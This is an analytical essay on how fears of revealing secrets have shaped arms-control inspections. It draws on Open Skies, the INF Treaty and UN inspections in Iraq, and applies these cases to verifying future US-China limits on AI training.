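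Air and land forces were harder to monitor from outside. A factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country trained men it could call up quickly. Inspectors could have checked limits on these forces. The Allies had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and the British and the French thought the supervision had worked.

Britain would not accept similar inspections at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it relied on other countries not knowing this. Ministers feared that France would lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany once it saw "the nakedness of the land". American officials worried that inspections would tell Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

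These worries appear in internal documents, so they are good evidence that the trade-off affected policy, but weaker evidence that safe inspections would have produced a general agreement. France wanted inspections to ensure that Germany stayed militarily inferior, and a German government that wanted equality would have had its own reasons to refuse. The naval treaty limits held until the mid-1930s. Political changes in Germany and Japan then gave both governments new aims, and they abandoned the limits even though battleships could be counted.

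### What the superpowers let each other see

In 1951 the CIA studied what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to count and verify each other's forces. According to Coe and Vaynman, it concluded that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. The CIA also compared what each side would learn, and judged that Soviet inspectors would gain a lot from seeing American atomic research, while American inspectors would benefit more from a general look at a closed society.

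In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on both sides, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately doubted they could accept them either, because inspectors who examined the part of a missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere might learn how it worked. The 1972 SALT I agreement did without inspectors because satellites had improved and negotiators had switched from counting missiles to counting launchers.

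In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that changes in the rockets mattered too. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its missile force. By 1971 its long-range missiles were in silos while its space rockets used large, well-known launch pads, so American analysts could easily tell them apart.

But the balance of forces also changed between 1964 and 1972. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up. Even perfect satellites would not have made the 1964 freeze attractive to the Soviets, so comparing the two years cannot show how much monitoring mattered on its own.

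The negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 show more directly how a change in monitoring can help. The treaty banned land-based missiles that travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could not track reliably. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, but American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to study stealth technology and radar. They called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since even a breakfast cereal factory would have been open to inspection. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

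One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers found a narrower solution than opening each missile's container. An X-ray sensor at the factory gate measured the second stage of each missile as it left, which was enough to tell the two apart. Soviet political leaders also came to see inspections as less risky. They concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would be embarrassing but would not weaken the country.

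Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three historical settings, including the one between the United States and Iraq, account for almost 40 percent of global arming over the past two centuries. This figure doesn't show how much spending safe inspections would have prevented, but it suggests that the trade-off has mattered in some of the most expensive arms races in history.

### Why AI may be in the dead zone

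Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. They consider how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely each sector uses the technology. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating, and if the technology is also widely used, that access exposes many unrelated secrets. They classify 24 technologies, some of which change category over time.

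| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles after 1970. States agreed on limits with few technical obstacles. | Warships and combat aircraft. States relied on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology. States accepted intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control. |

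The American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons are a useful test because the two governments were reaching other agreements at about the same time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was not a weapon. The two sides signed an agreement on long-range missiles in June 1979 but made little progress on anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections of space systems could reveal too much about American forces. Later in the decade, both sides accepted inspectors at missile sites but still could not agree on how to verify an anti-satellite ban.

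Only five of Vaynman and Volpe's cases fall in the dead zone, too few to show that agreement is impossible. One of the five, biotechnology, produced a treaty banning biological weapons, although without effective verification. But Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both properties that make verification difficult: its military purpose may be visible only in the code, and armies and businesses will use it for almost everything.

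In their collection, Kreps and colleagues reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors learn little about a country's conventional forces by visiting its power plants. But to verify limits on advanced AI models, inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, any of which could reveal military or commercial secrets.

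As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware or giving it a technical watermark. Companies might join for access to government contracts and other valuable markets. But a state that wanted to cheat could leave the watermark off, and its rivals would again have to look for military AI that resembled civilian AI.

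The dead-zone argument applies most clearly to agreements that ban military AI and permit civilian AI. If states limited the size of every training run, inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the interwar years. The great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military, and spies might have been able to check compliance, but the ban would have enormously harmed the civilian economy. A limit on all large AI models would also sacrifice civilian benefits, and inspectors might still have to visit data centres that did secret work.

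### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size. A joint body would compare data centre records with chip inventories and ask for closer access if something looked wrong. Both countries could continue developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

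Large data centres are easier to monitor than biological laboratories because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But one data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Daley points out that its records could show how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Even summaries could reveal how often a company runs experiments or how often its chips fail. A rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

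Daley argues that these risks can create a feedback loop. A state that fears what its rival might infer will restrict access. The rival is then less sure that the state is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification. That requires more access, which worsens the original fear. Better AI analysis speeds up the loop because it helps inspectors detect cheating and helps spies interpret the same evidence.

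The loop depends on how much doubt governments are willing to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty was acceptable, rather than findings from seismology.

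Science could not settle the dispute. Suppose instruments detect 50 ambiguous tremors in a year and inspectors choose sites at random. If one tremor is a secret test, three inspections have a 6 percent chance of finding it and seven have a 14 percent chance. If ten are, three inspections have about a 50 percent chance of finding at least one and seven have about an 81 percent chance. Experts can calculate these figures, but a government still has to decide how much a single missed test matters and what risk of exposure would deter its rival.

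Opponents of a ban could also point to a real method of evasion, which was to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other evidence a test would leave. Opponents could choose assumptions that made cheating look easy, and supporters could stress the difficulty.

According to a 1963 American government paper cited by Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet Union worried mainly that inspectors might find targets for an attack on its forces. The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the test ban treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

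Daley does not think the loop makes agreement impossible. Scientists from several countries spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used their work in a comprehensive test-ban treaty. Daley recommends similar joint tests for AI, on a much faster schedule, before governments commit to fixed positions.

Better spying could also weaken the loop. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the harm from inspections depends on how much more a rival learns from them than it could learn otherwise. If AI already lets intelligence agencies infer a lot from satellite images, electricity use and company hiring, inspections may reveal few extra secrets. The agencies might even verify some limits without inspections. Whether AI makes agreement harder therefore depends on whether it increases the value of inspectors' records more than it improves ordinary intelligence.

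### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party, much like Forethought's confidential auditor, could avoid the trade-off. But the inspected state would have to trust that its rival had not infiltrated the inspectors, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. Cryptography might reduce the need for that trust.

In one possible system, each AI chip records how much computation it has done and signs the record with a secret key, so any later change is detectable. The operator then proves that the records add up to less than the agreed limit. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could let inspectors check the total without seeing the records. The INF sensor did something similar with a physical measurement.

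Supporters think much of this is feasible. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's data or weights (the numbers it learns in training). Harack concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technical advances, and some with existing hardware.

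*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November, explains how to turn broad goals into specific claims that each country can check. It describes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues also call for research that both countries can trust, because the methods vary in maturity and still need testing.

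These methods could prove that a record is authentic, that particular chips stayed below a limit, or that a particular model passed an agreed test. Such proofs depend on assumptions about the hardware and software that produce them. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrow verification tasks, but have not shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

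Even a perfect proof reveals some information through its answer. If an inspector could ask repeatedly whether a training run was above or below a given size, changing the size each time, ten answers would be enough to place the run's size in one of 1,024 ranges. States would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

Diplomacy has not yet reached this stage. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes talks on AI safety as an important result of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but warns that disputes over access and verification could derail them. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments agreed in September to keep talking and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national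 security. This confidence-building measure would largely avoid the trade-off because each government could decide what to report, but for the same reason it would verify very little.

Even if the cryptography worked perfectly, inspectors would still need to find any chips a state had not declared. They would also have to revise the limits as AI improved, because a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model with less computation, and a model can gain new abilities by using more computation when it answers questions. An accurate report would be of little use if it arrived after a state had trained and copied a forbidden model.

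Even with perfect verification, states could still reject an agreement they did not want. Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". A state that expects a lasting monopoly on advanced AI has little reason to give its rival warning. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an arms race only wastes resources, so removing the trade-off between transparency and security always makes a deal possible. AI races also produce useful technology, and if each state gains more from that technology than it loses by racing, the two are in deadlock even if inspectors catch every violation and reveal nothing else.

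## Open Skies: the 1955 rejection and the treaty's collapse

In July 1955, at a summit in Geneva with the leaders of the Soviet Union, Britain and France, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union open themselves to inspection without first agreeing to limit arms. Under the plan, which became known as Open Skies, each would give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and allow aerial photography of its territory (Eisenhower, 1955, *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*). Eisenhower said this would guard against surprise attack and make disarmament easier later, though he conceded that nobody knew how to verify the elimination of nuclear weapons.

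### Why Moscow refused

Nikita Khrushchev, who held the real power, rejected the plan at the buffet after the meeting, though Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, had not rejected it during the session. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only let each side's intelligence services confirm what they already half knew. He wanted arms reductions, and the American plan would leave arsenals as they were or let them grow. Eisenhower reminded Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, how much he would have valued good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in wartime, and the example tended to support their case because commanders use such photographs to choose targets.

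Soviet leaders did not object to all inspection. The day before, Zhukov had told Eisenhower that inspecting airfields and missile factories would be "entirely possible" in the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Luncheon, President's Villa, Geneva* (1955). In May the Soviet government had proposed posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to watch for armies massing. Observers there could have warned of an invasion without mapping every base. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) pointed out that a nuclear attack might come before any army moved. In that case, the posts would have given no warning of the attack Americans feared most.

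Sergei Khrushchev, in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, recalls that his father, Nikita, was hiding Soviet weakness because he worried that Western governments would consider a nuclear attack if they discovered it. Eisenhower had given him a brochure of photographs taken from six miles up, the last of which showed a man reading a newspaper in his yard. The brochure convinced him to keep American aircraft out. A son's memory is not conclusive, but Peter Jones, who wrote a book on Open Skies, also concludes that the refusal came largely from fear of exposing weakness (*Peter Jones's "Open Skies"*, The Page 99 Test, 2014).

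The Soviet Union would also have learned much less than the United States. Eisenhower told the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, that the Russians already knew where American bases were. His example, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President’s Breakfast, President’s Villa, Geneva* (1955), was a published American report containing "a perfect bomber's map" of the Hanford nuclear site. Anyone could photograph almost all of the United States from a hired plane.

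This problem is harder to solve than the one in Fearon's example of Japan in 1904, because Japan would have gained from proving its strength. An inspector who proved that the Soviet Union was weak would have revealed what Khrushchev wanted to hide. A confidential auditor might still have helped by reporting only whether either side was preparing an attack, but aerial photography could not be limited in that way.

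The refusal made Western governments suspect that Moscow was hiding something dangerous. They should have inferred very little from it, because the Soviet Union had reasons to refuse whether it was strong or weak.

### A sincere offer or a move for advantage

American officials saw advantages in the plan. In *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, Dulles (1955) reported that military advisers agreed the United States would learn more than the Soviet Union. He also hoped the offer would blunt the Soviet slogan "ban the bomb". He wanted it to look spontaneous and warned that nobody in Washington should suggest otherwise. But a panel of advisers had recommended mutual overflights in June, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* (1955). Nelson Rockefeller, a presidential adviser who backed the idea, had prepared a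 booklet for Eisenhower called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva".

The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, argues that the administration had little interest in arms control the Soviets might accept. American strategy depended on nuclear superiority, and Moscow would insist on parity. Officials therefore assumed the Soviets would probably refuse Open Skies. Trachtenberg also doubts that the flights would have done much to prevent a surprise attack. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American nuclear bombers, said he could launch one against Russia no matter how many flights there were.

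The best evidence that the proposal was sincere comes from secret discussions, where there was no public to impress. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Khrushchev had asked Eisenhower to accept the Soviet inspection plan. Eisenhower replied that he would if the Soviets accepted his, and Khrushchev did not answer. A week after the speech, Dulles urged his colleagues not to treat the proposal as a "propaganda stunt" and suggested sending Moscow a detailed version. Eisenhower wanted to keep pressing it, even if that meant accepting some Soviet ideas.

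Eisenhower probably would have gone through with the exchange, partly because he thought the United States would lose almost nothing by it. He would get reassurance and a great deal of intelligence if the Soviets accepted, and a propaganda victory if they refused. In Bohlen's account, Khrushchev said he was convinced that Eisenhower was sincere, but refused anyway. Even a sincere president could not promise that a later one, or LeMay, would never use the photographs to plan an attack.

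### What Moscow wanted in return

Over the following year, Soviet officials treated aerial inspection as a concession they could trade. In November 1955 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said the Soviet Union might accept it in the final stage of disarmament, when the powers would abolish nuclear weapons. Neither side expected to reach that stage. By early 1956 Soviet officials were suggesting that flights could start earlier, but they did not say when.

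*Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* argues that an agreement would really have required a large cut in American forces. In 1952 the United States had proposed limiting its own army and those of the Soviet Union and China to between 1 million and 1.5 million men each, expecting the communist governments to refuse. In May 1955 Moscow agreed to those limits. Washington then shelved its own proposal, because it would have had to give up its overseas bases or greatly reduce the forces there. Britain and France still wanted the cuts and disliked the American insistence that inspection come first.

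In the summer of 1956 the United States stopped insisting that flights come before disarmament and hinted that it would accept a trial over a small area. By then Soviet officials had hardened their position, and Andrei Gromyko was calling the flights "notorious". The United States was unwilling to make the deep arms cuts Moscow asked for, so nobody can know whether Moscow would have opened its skies in return. The case therefore does not show that a state with something to hide will refuse transparency whatever it is offered.

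### The U-2 flights

The United States soon began taking the photographs without permission. On 4 July 1956 a U-2 spy plane crossed into the Soviet Union for the first time. Soviet radar tracked the plane, contrary to the CIA's expectations, but no Soviet fighter or missile could reach it. Sergei Khrushchev recalls that his father, Nikita, hated to protest because he thought the Americans would enjoy his helplessness.

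The U-2 flights showed that Soviet bomber and missile programmes were less advanced than Americans had feared, which let the United States avoid an immediate and costly buildup, according to The Moscow Times' *Son of U-2 Pilot Gary Powers Has Own Mission in Russia*. American leaders learned some of what Khrushchev had been hiding, and the attack he feared did not come, though he could not have counted on that in 1955.

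Secret flights caused problems that an agreed exchange of photographs would have avoided. Khrushchev worried that the U-2 might carry an atomic bomb, until his aircraft designers told him it was too light. On 1 May 1960, shortly before a summit in Paris, a Soviet missile shot down the 24th flight. *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* describes how the resulting strain contributed to the later collapse of disarmament talks. The American secretary of state, Christian Herter, defended the flights partly by pointing out that Moscow had rejected Open Skies. Soviet Weekly (1960) printed a reply repeating Khrushchev's claim at Geneva that such proposals served American intelligence.

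Satellites made the argument less important because both superpowers came to tolerate being photographed from space. American Heritage describes this as accepting Eisenhower's proposal without a formal agreement.

### How the treaty worked

President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in May 1989 as a test of Soviet openness and extended it to every member of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The Soviet government resisted again, but the new Russian government agreed, and 24 states signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It came into force on 1 January 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

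Russia accepted inspection in 1992 although it was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been in 1955, so weakness alone does not make a state refuse. Moscow had less to lose by then because it could retaliate against a nuclear attack and American satellites had been photographing its bases for three decades. It also wanted good relations with the West, and a 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe had partly met Khrushchev's demand that inspection accompany arms reductions.

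*Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019) explains that each member had to accept a certain number of flights a year and could make the same number itself. The United States had a quota of 42, but other members requested only two flights over it in 2005. A country could restrict a flight for air safety but not to protect military secrets.

The rules also limited what the visitors could learn. Their cameras could show details down to about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck but well short of the best technology. The visitors could not intercept radio signals. The host country inspected the aircraft before the flight and could insist that the visitors use one of its own planes instead. Any member could obtain the images, so countries without spy satellites also benefited.

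By the beginning of 2019 the treaty's members had made 1,426 flights, including more than 500 by the United States and its allies over Russia. By early 2014 the United States and its allies had photographed Russian forces and military movements in and around Ukraine on more than ten flights. Governments could share these pictures without exposing secret satellites, and Russia could not easily dismiss images taken under rules it had accepted. The pictures documented Russia's actions but did not make it withdraw.

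### How the treaty fell apart

The hardest dispute to settle was about Georgia. The treaty did not allow flights within 10 kilometres of the border with a state outside the treaty. Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia, South Ossetia and Abkhazia, as independent states, so it applied this rule to their borders. Most other countries considered them part of Georgia, which was a member. Because of this dispute, the members could not agree on a schedule and made no regular flights in 2018.

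Russia also limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, a limit that was not in the treaty. Russia complained that earlier flights, especially a Polish one in 2014, had zigzagged across the area and disrupted civilian air traffic. The United States responded by restricting Russian flights over its Pacific Fleet in Hawaii and its missile interceptors in Alaska. In September 2019 Russia refused to let the United States and Canada observe a military exercise. Members did settle some disputes, including one about how low aircraft could fly over Chechnya.

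American support was weakening too. Eisenhower had thought the United States would lose nothing by allowing overflights. But the Stimson Center noted that by 2016 some senior American officers were complaining that the treaty made their country uncomfortably transparent. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency worried that Russia could learn too much from digital photographs. The American observation planes dated from the 1960s, and in 2017 the United States could not complete about a third of its planned missions over Russia. Congress restricted money for new planes, though it later approved nearly $150 million for two.

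In May 2020 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty because of Russian violations, and it did so on 22 November. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images of its territory to the United States, but they gave no such guarantee. After the Biden administration declined to rejoin, Russia left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine.

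The treaty remains in force among 32 states, but 28 of them belong to NATO and have little need to inspect one another. Ukraine and Belarus are still members, but no member has a right to fly over Russia, the country most of them wanted to watch. The Fulcrum considers a new agreement on this scale unlikely in the near term.

Skeptics take this as evidence that a transparency agreement can work technically and still collapse when relations get worse. Aerial photographs could not settle the dispute over whether South Ossetia was a country. But the treaty survived years of worsening relations, including Russia's war with Georgia in 2008 and its seizure of Crimea in 2014. Russia kept taking part for 14 years after suspending a separate treaty on conventional forces in 2007. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, argued that the flights preserved some transparency and trust even when relations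 were tense.

The United States may also have left because it could get most of the pictures it wanted from satellites, so it had less to lose than its allies did. Bell and Wier reply that a country has three or four days' warning of a satellite pass but only 24 hours' notice of a flight, and that a plane can turn back for another look. Those advantages are real, but they were not enough to keep the United States in the treaty. An AI treaty might give its members a stronger reason to stay, because satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what it is training.

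An AI treaty would also require more of its members than Open Skies did. Open Skies did not limit any weapons, so a state could keep all its forces and still comply. A government that accepted a limit on AI training would have to let inspectors in and hold back its own development, and both would be harder to defend at home if relations worsened.

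## Iraq: inspections from 1991 to 2003 and the war that followed

Iraq admitted inspectors because it had lost a war. An American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in early 1991, and on 3 April the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Sanctions would stay in place until it did. In 2003 the United States invaded, giving those weapons as its main reason, and found no stockpiles. Skeptics conclude that inspections cannot overcome hostility between governments. Defenders reply that the inspectors had largely succeeded and that Washington ignored them.

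### Disarmament in secret

The Security Council set up a UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. It gave responsibility for the nuclear programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards on Iraq's reactors had not uncovered a secret effort to build a bomb. *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly 2025) recounts that the United States was also surprised by how far that effort had got.

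Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, first tried to hide his weapons. Charles Duelfer, who later led the American search for them, writes that the first inspections in June and July 1991 were more intrusive than Iraq had expected (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004). When the inspectors exposed blatant cheating, the Security Council demanded wider access but did not use force. That summer Saddam ordered his officials to destroy most of the remaining weapons without telling the inspectors. His son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, had advised him to declare only what the UN already knew about.

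Iraq kept its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, and falsely claimed that the plant made pesticide and protein. In mid-1995 Iraqi officials offered to satisfy UNSCOM on biological weapons if it reported favourably on missiles and chemical weapons. UNSCOM's report was positive enough that Iraq partly admitted it had made biological weapons. A few weeks later, in August, Kamel defected to Jordan. Iraqi leaders then admitted much more because they feared he would reveal the rest. In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al Hakam.

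In 1998, UNSCOM reported evidence that Iraq had put the nerve agent VX in missile warheads, which Iraq had denied. Iraqi leaders concluded that they would never satisfy the inspectors, and in August they stopped cooperating fully. In December the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for about four days. Iraqi officials said that if they had to live under sanctions, they preferred to do so without inspections. They could also wait, because a UN programme that let Iraq sell oil to pay for food gave Saddam opportunities for corruption. Duelfer estimates that Iraq's revenue from this corruption rose from $250 million in 1996 to $2.76 billion in 2001.

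### Four months in 2002 and 2003

Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. It refused to deal with UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), until September 2002, when the United States was preparing for war. Resolution 1441, passed on 8 November, imposed tougher terms, and inspectors returned that month.

On 27 January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. On 7 March he reported better cooperation. Iraq had begun destroying its Al Samud II missiles, which UN experts had found to exceed the range limit. Blix had found no stockpiles, but Iraq still could not account for all its past weapons, and he thought settling the remaining questions would take months. At the same meeting Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said his inspectors had found no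 evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The inspectors withdrew before Iraq had finished destroying the missiles, and the invasion began on 20 March.

Before the war, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq was making chemical weapons again and probably had up to 500 tonnes of them. Duelfer's team, the Iraq Survey Group, searched for more than a year and found only a few old chemical munitions. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had abandoned its biological weapons programme in 1995 and 1996.

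It also found that Saddam still wanted such weapons and intended to rebuild some of his programmes once sanctions ended, although he had no written plan. In 2003 Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months, and its engineers had designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres. A perfectly accurate inspector would therefore have reported that Iraq had no banned stockpile, had one banned missile, and had a ruler who would probably try again.

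### Inspectors in the palaces

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspections because they could have helped his enemies overthrow him. In this case, the security at stake in their transparency–security trade-off was Saddam's own. The United States was supporting Iraqis who wanted to depose or kill him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but the visits would also have shown them how his guards protected him. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal safety.

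The pattern of obstruction supports the explanation that Iraq resisted inspections to protect Saddam and his regime. Almost every site where Iraq blocked a visit was connected to Saddam's security, and in captured recordings his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. In late 2002, when Saddam asked senior officials how to respond to Resolution 1441, he began by ruling out reconnaissance flights, interviews with scientists and visits to palaces. American leaders mostly took such refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, though a few intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might be worried about his own safety.

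Coe and Vaynman go further and say that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and the war would not have happened. Iraq's conduct in the early years is evidence against this. It was hiding real weapons in 1991 and a biological weapons plant until 1995. Saddam also objected to permanent monitoring as a violation of Iraq's sovereignty. His fear of a coup explains the later obstruction better than the earlier deception.

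### Keeping Iran guessing

Another explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Saddam believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq from defeat. Duelfer reports that Saddam said after his capture that he had been deliberately ambiguous to deter Iran. Proof of disarmament that satisfied Washington would also have revealed to Tehran that Iraq was weak. An inspector who reported privately to Washington might have helped, but only if Saddam had trusted the Americans to keep his secret.

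The evidence for this account is weaker than its popularity suggests. It comes largely from prisoners, and Duelfer warns that Saddam's only reason to talk was to shape how he would be remembered. A defeated ruler might prefer to say that he had been bluffing. Pauly found no new support for the story in the captured records. He found that Iraqi officials repeatedly admitted only what they thought the inspectors already knew, because they expected further confessions to bring further punishment. Saddam did worry about Iran, but that does not show that the worry determined how he treated the inspectors.

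### The cheater's dilemma

According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), Iraqi officials saw no safe choice. Revealing more about Iraq's past weapons would confirm that it had been lying and make the Security Council less willing to lift sanctions, but the sanctions would also stay if Iraq kept denying the weapons.

After Kamel defected, for example, Iraq admitted that it had hidden long-range missiles but said it had destroyed them all by the end of 1991. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence to the contrary. But Iraq had destroyed the missiles in secret, and with them the best evidence that it had disarmed, so inspectors could not verify the claim at the time. The admission made them more suspicious, and they demanded more intrusive inspections.

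The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma* notes that Iraqi officials kept behaving as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Braut-Hegghammer attributes this partly to principal-agent problems, which arise when subordinates have different incentives from the person giving the orders. Saddam had jailed or killed people close to him, and an official who disclosed something embarrassing could not be sure that Saddam would remember authorising it.

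Pauly thinks this puts too much of the blame on Iraq. He argues that the United States could not convince Iraq that compliance would end the sanctions, which is a commitment problem on the American side. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. He was exaggerating, since Al Hakam was still standing. Iraqi leaders continued to discuss how to get the sanctions lifted until about 1998, when the Clinton administration made it clearer than before that the sanctions would last as long as Saddam stayed in power. After that, Iraqi leaders had very little to gain from an honest declaration.

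### The temptation of preventive war

In a Duck of Minerva blog post summarising their article *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro explain the war without assuming that either side was irrational. They argue that the United States invaded mainly to stop a suspected nuclear programme, which it thought would shift power quickly and sharply towards Iraq. In their theory, a state that can see whether its rival is arming can deter it from starting by threatening to attack. The threat is less reliable when the rival can arm in secret, and the state may then attack a rival that has no programme at all.

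An invented example shows how reliable inspections would have had to be to remove the case for war. Suppose a nuclear-armed Iraq would do the United States 100 units of harm and a preventive war would do it 20. War then looks better whenever the chance of a hidden programme is above 20 percent. If American leaders initially put that chance at 50 percent, inspections that find nothing will bring it below 20 percent only if they would have caught a real programme more than 75 percent of the time. If the leaders start at 80 percent, the inspections would need to catch one about 94 percent of the time.

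Iraq's record of deception raised the initial suspicion and made a clean inspection report less convincing. According to the official inquiry that Coe and Vaynman cite, American agencies had concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq still had weapons programmes. They had little direct evidence, but they expected little from a government so good at hiding things. Analysts who reason this way will hardly change their minds when an inspector finds nothing.

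Debs and Monteiro believe that inspections could not prove that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman disagree, saying that enough inspectors with permanent access to every suspicious place would have satisfied Washington, and that the Iraq Survey Group later did such a search at modest cost. But the group worked in an occupied country and could question the captured leadership. Even then, it could not examine every munitions depot or document what had happened to all of Iraq's biological agents. Its search settled the question of stockpiles to Washington's satisfaction, but no government still in power would have allowed a search like it.

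Even perfect inspections could not have shown Washington what Saddam would do after the sanctions ended. Long-term monitoring could have given warning if he restarted his weapons programs, and the Security Council had planned for such monitoring, including controls on Iraq's imports. Before the war, the Washington Institute worried that governments would lose the will to keep monitoring if inspectors returned and found little.

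The calculation also depends on how much harm an armed Iraq would do. The Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, cites the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz, who said that Iraq did not use its chemical weapons in 1991 because of American threats of retaliation. If deterrence would have worked again, the harm to the United States from a nuclear-armed Iraq might have been much less than 100, and the case for preventive war would have been weaker whatever the inspectors found.

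### Whether a clean report could have stopped the war

All of these accounts leave open the possibility that Washington wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found. Record (2008), in *Why the Bush Administration Invaded Iraq*, argues that people who had wanted him gone since 1991 turned public anger over the attacks of 11 September 2001 into support for a war against him. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) pointed out two months before the invasion that no other member of the Security Council had regime change as its official policy, and blamed the American policy for the Council's dispute over inspections. Some scholars think the United States mainly wanted to demonstrate its strength by defeating a defiant enemy, a purpose that no Iraqi concession could have served.

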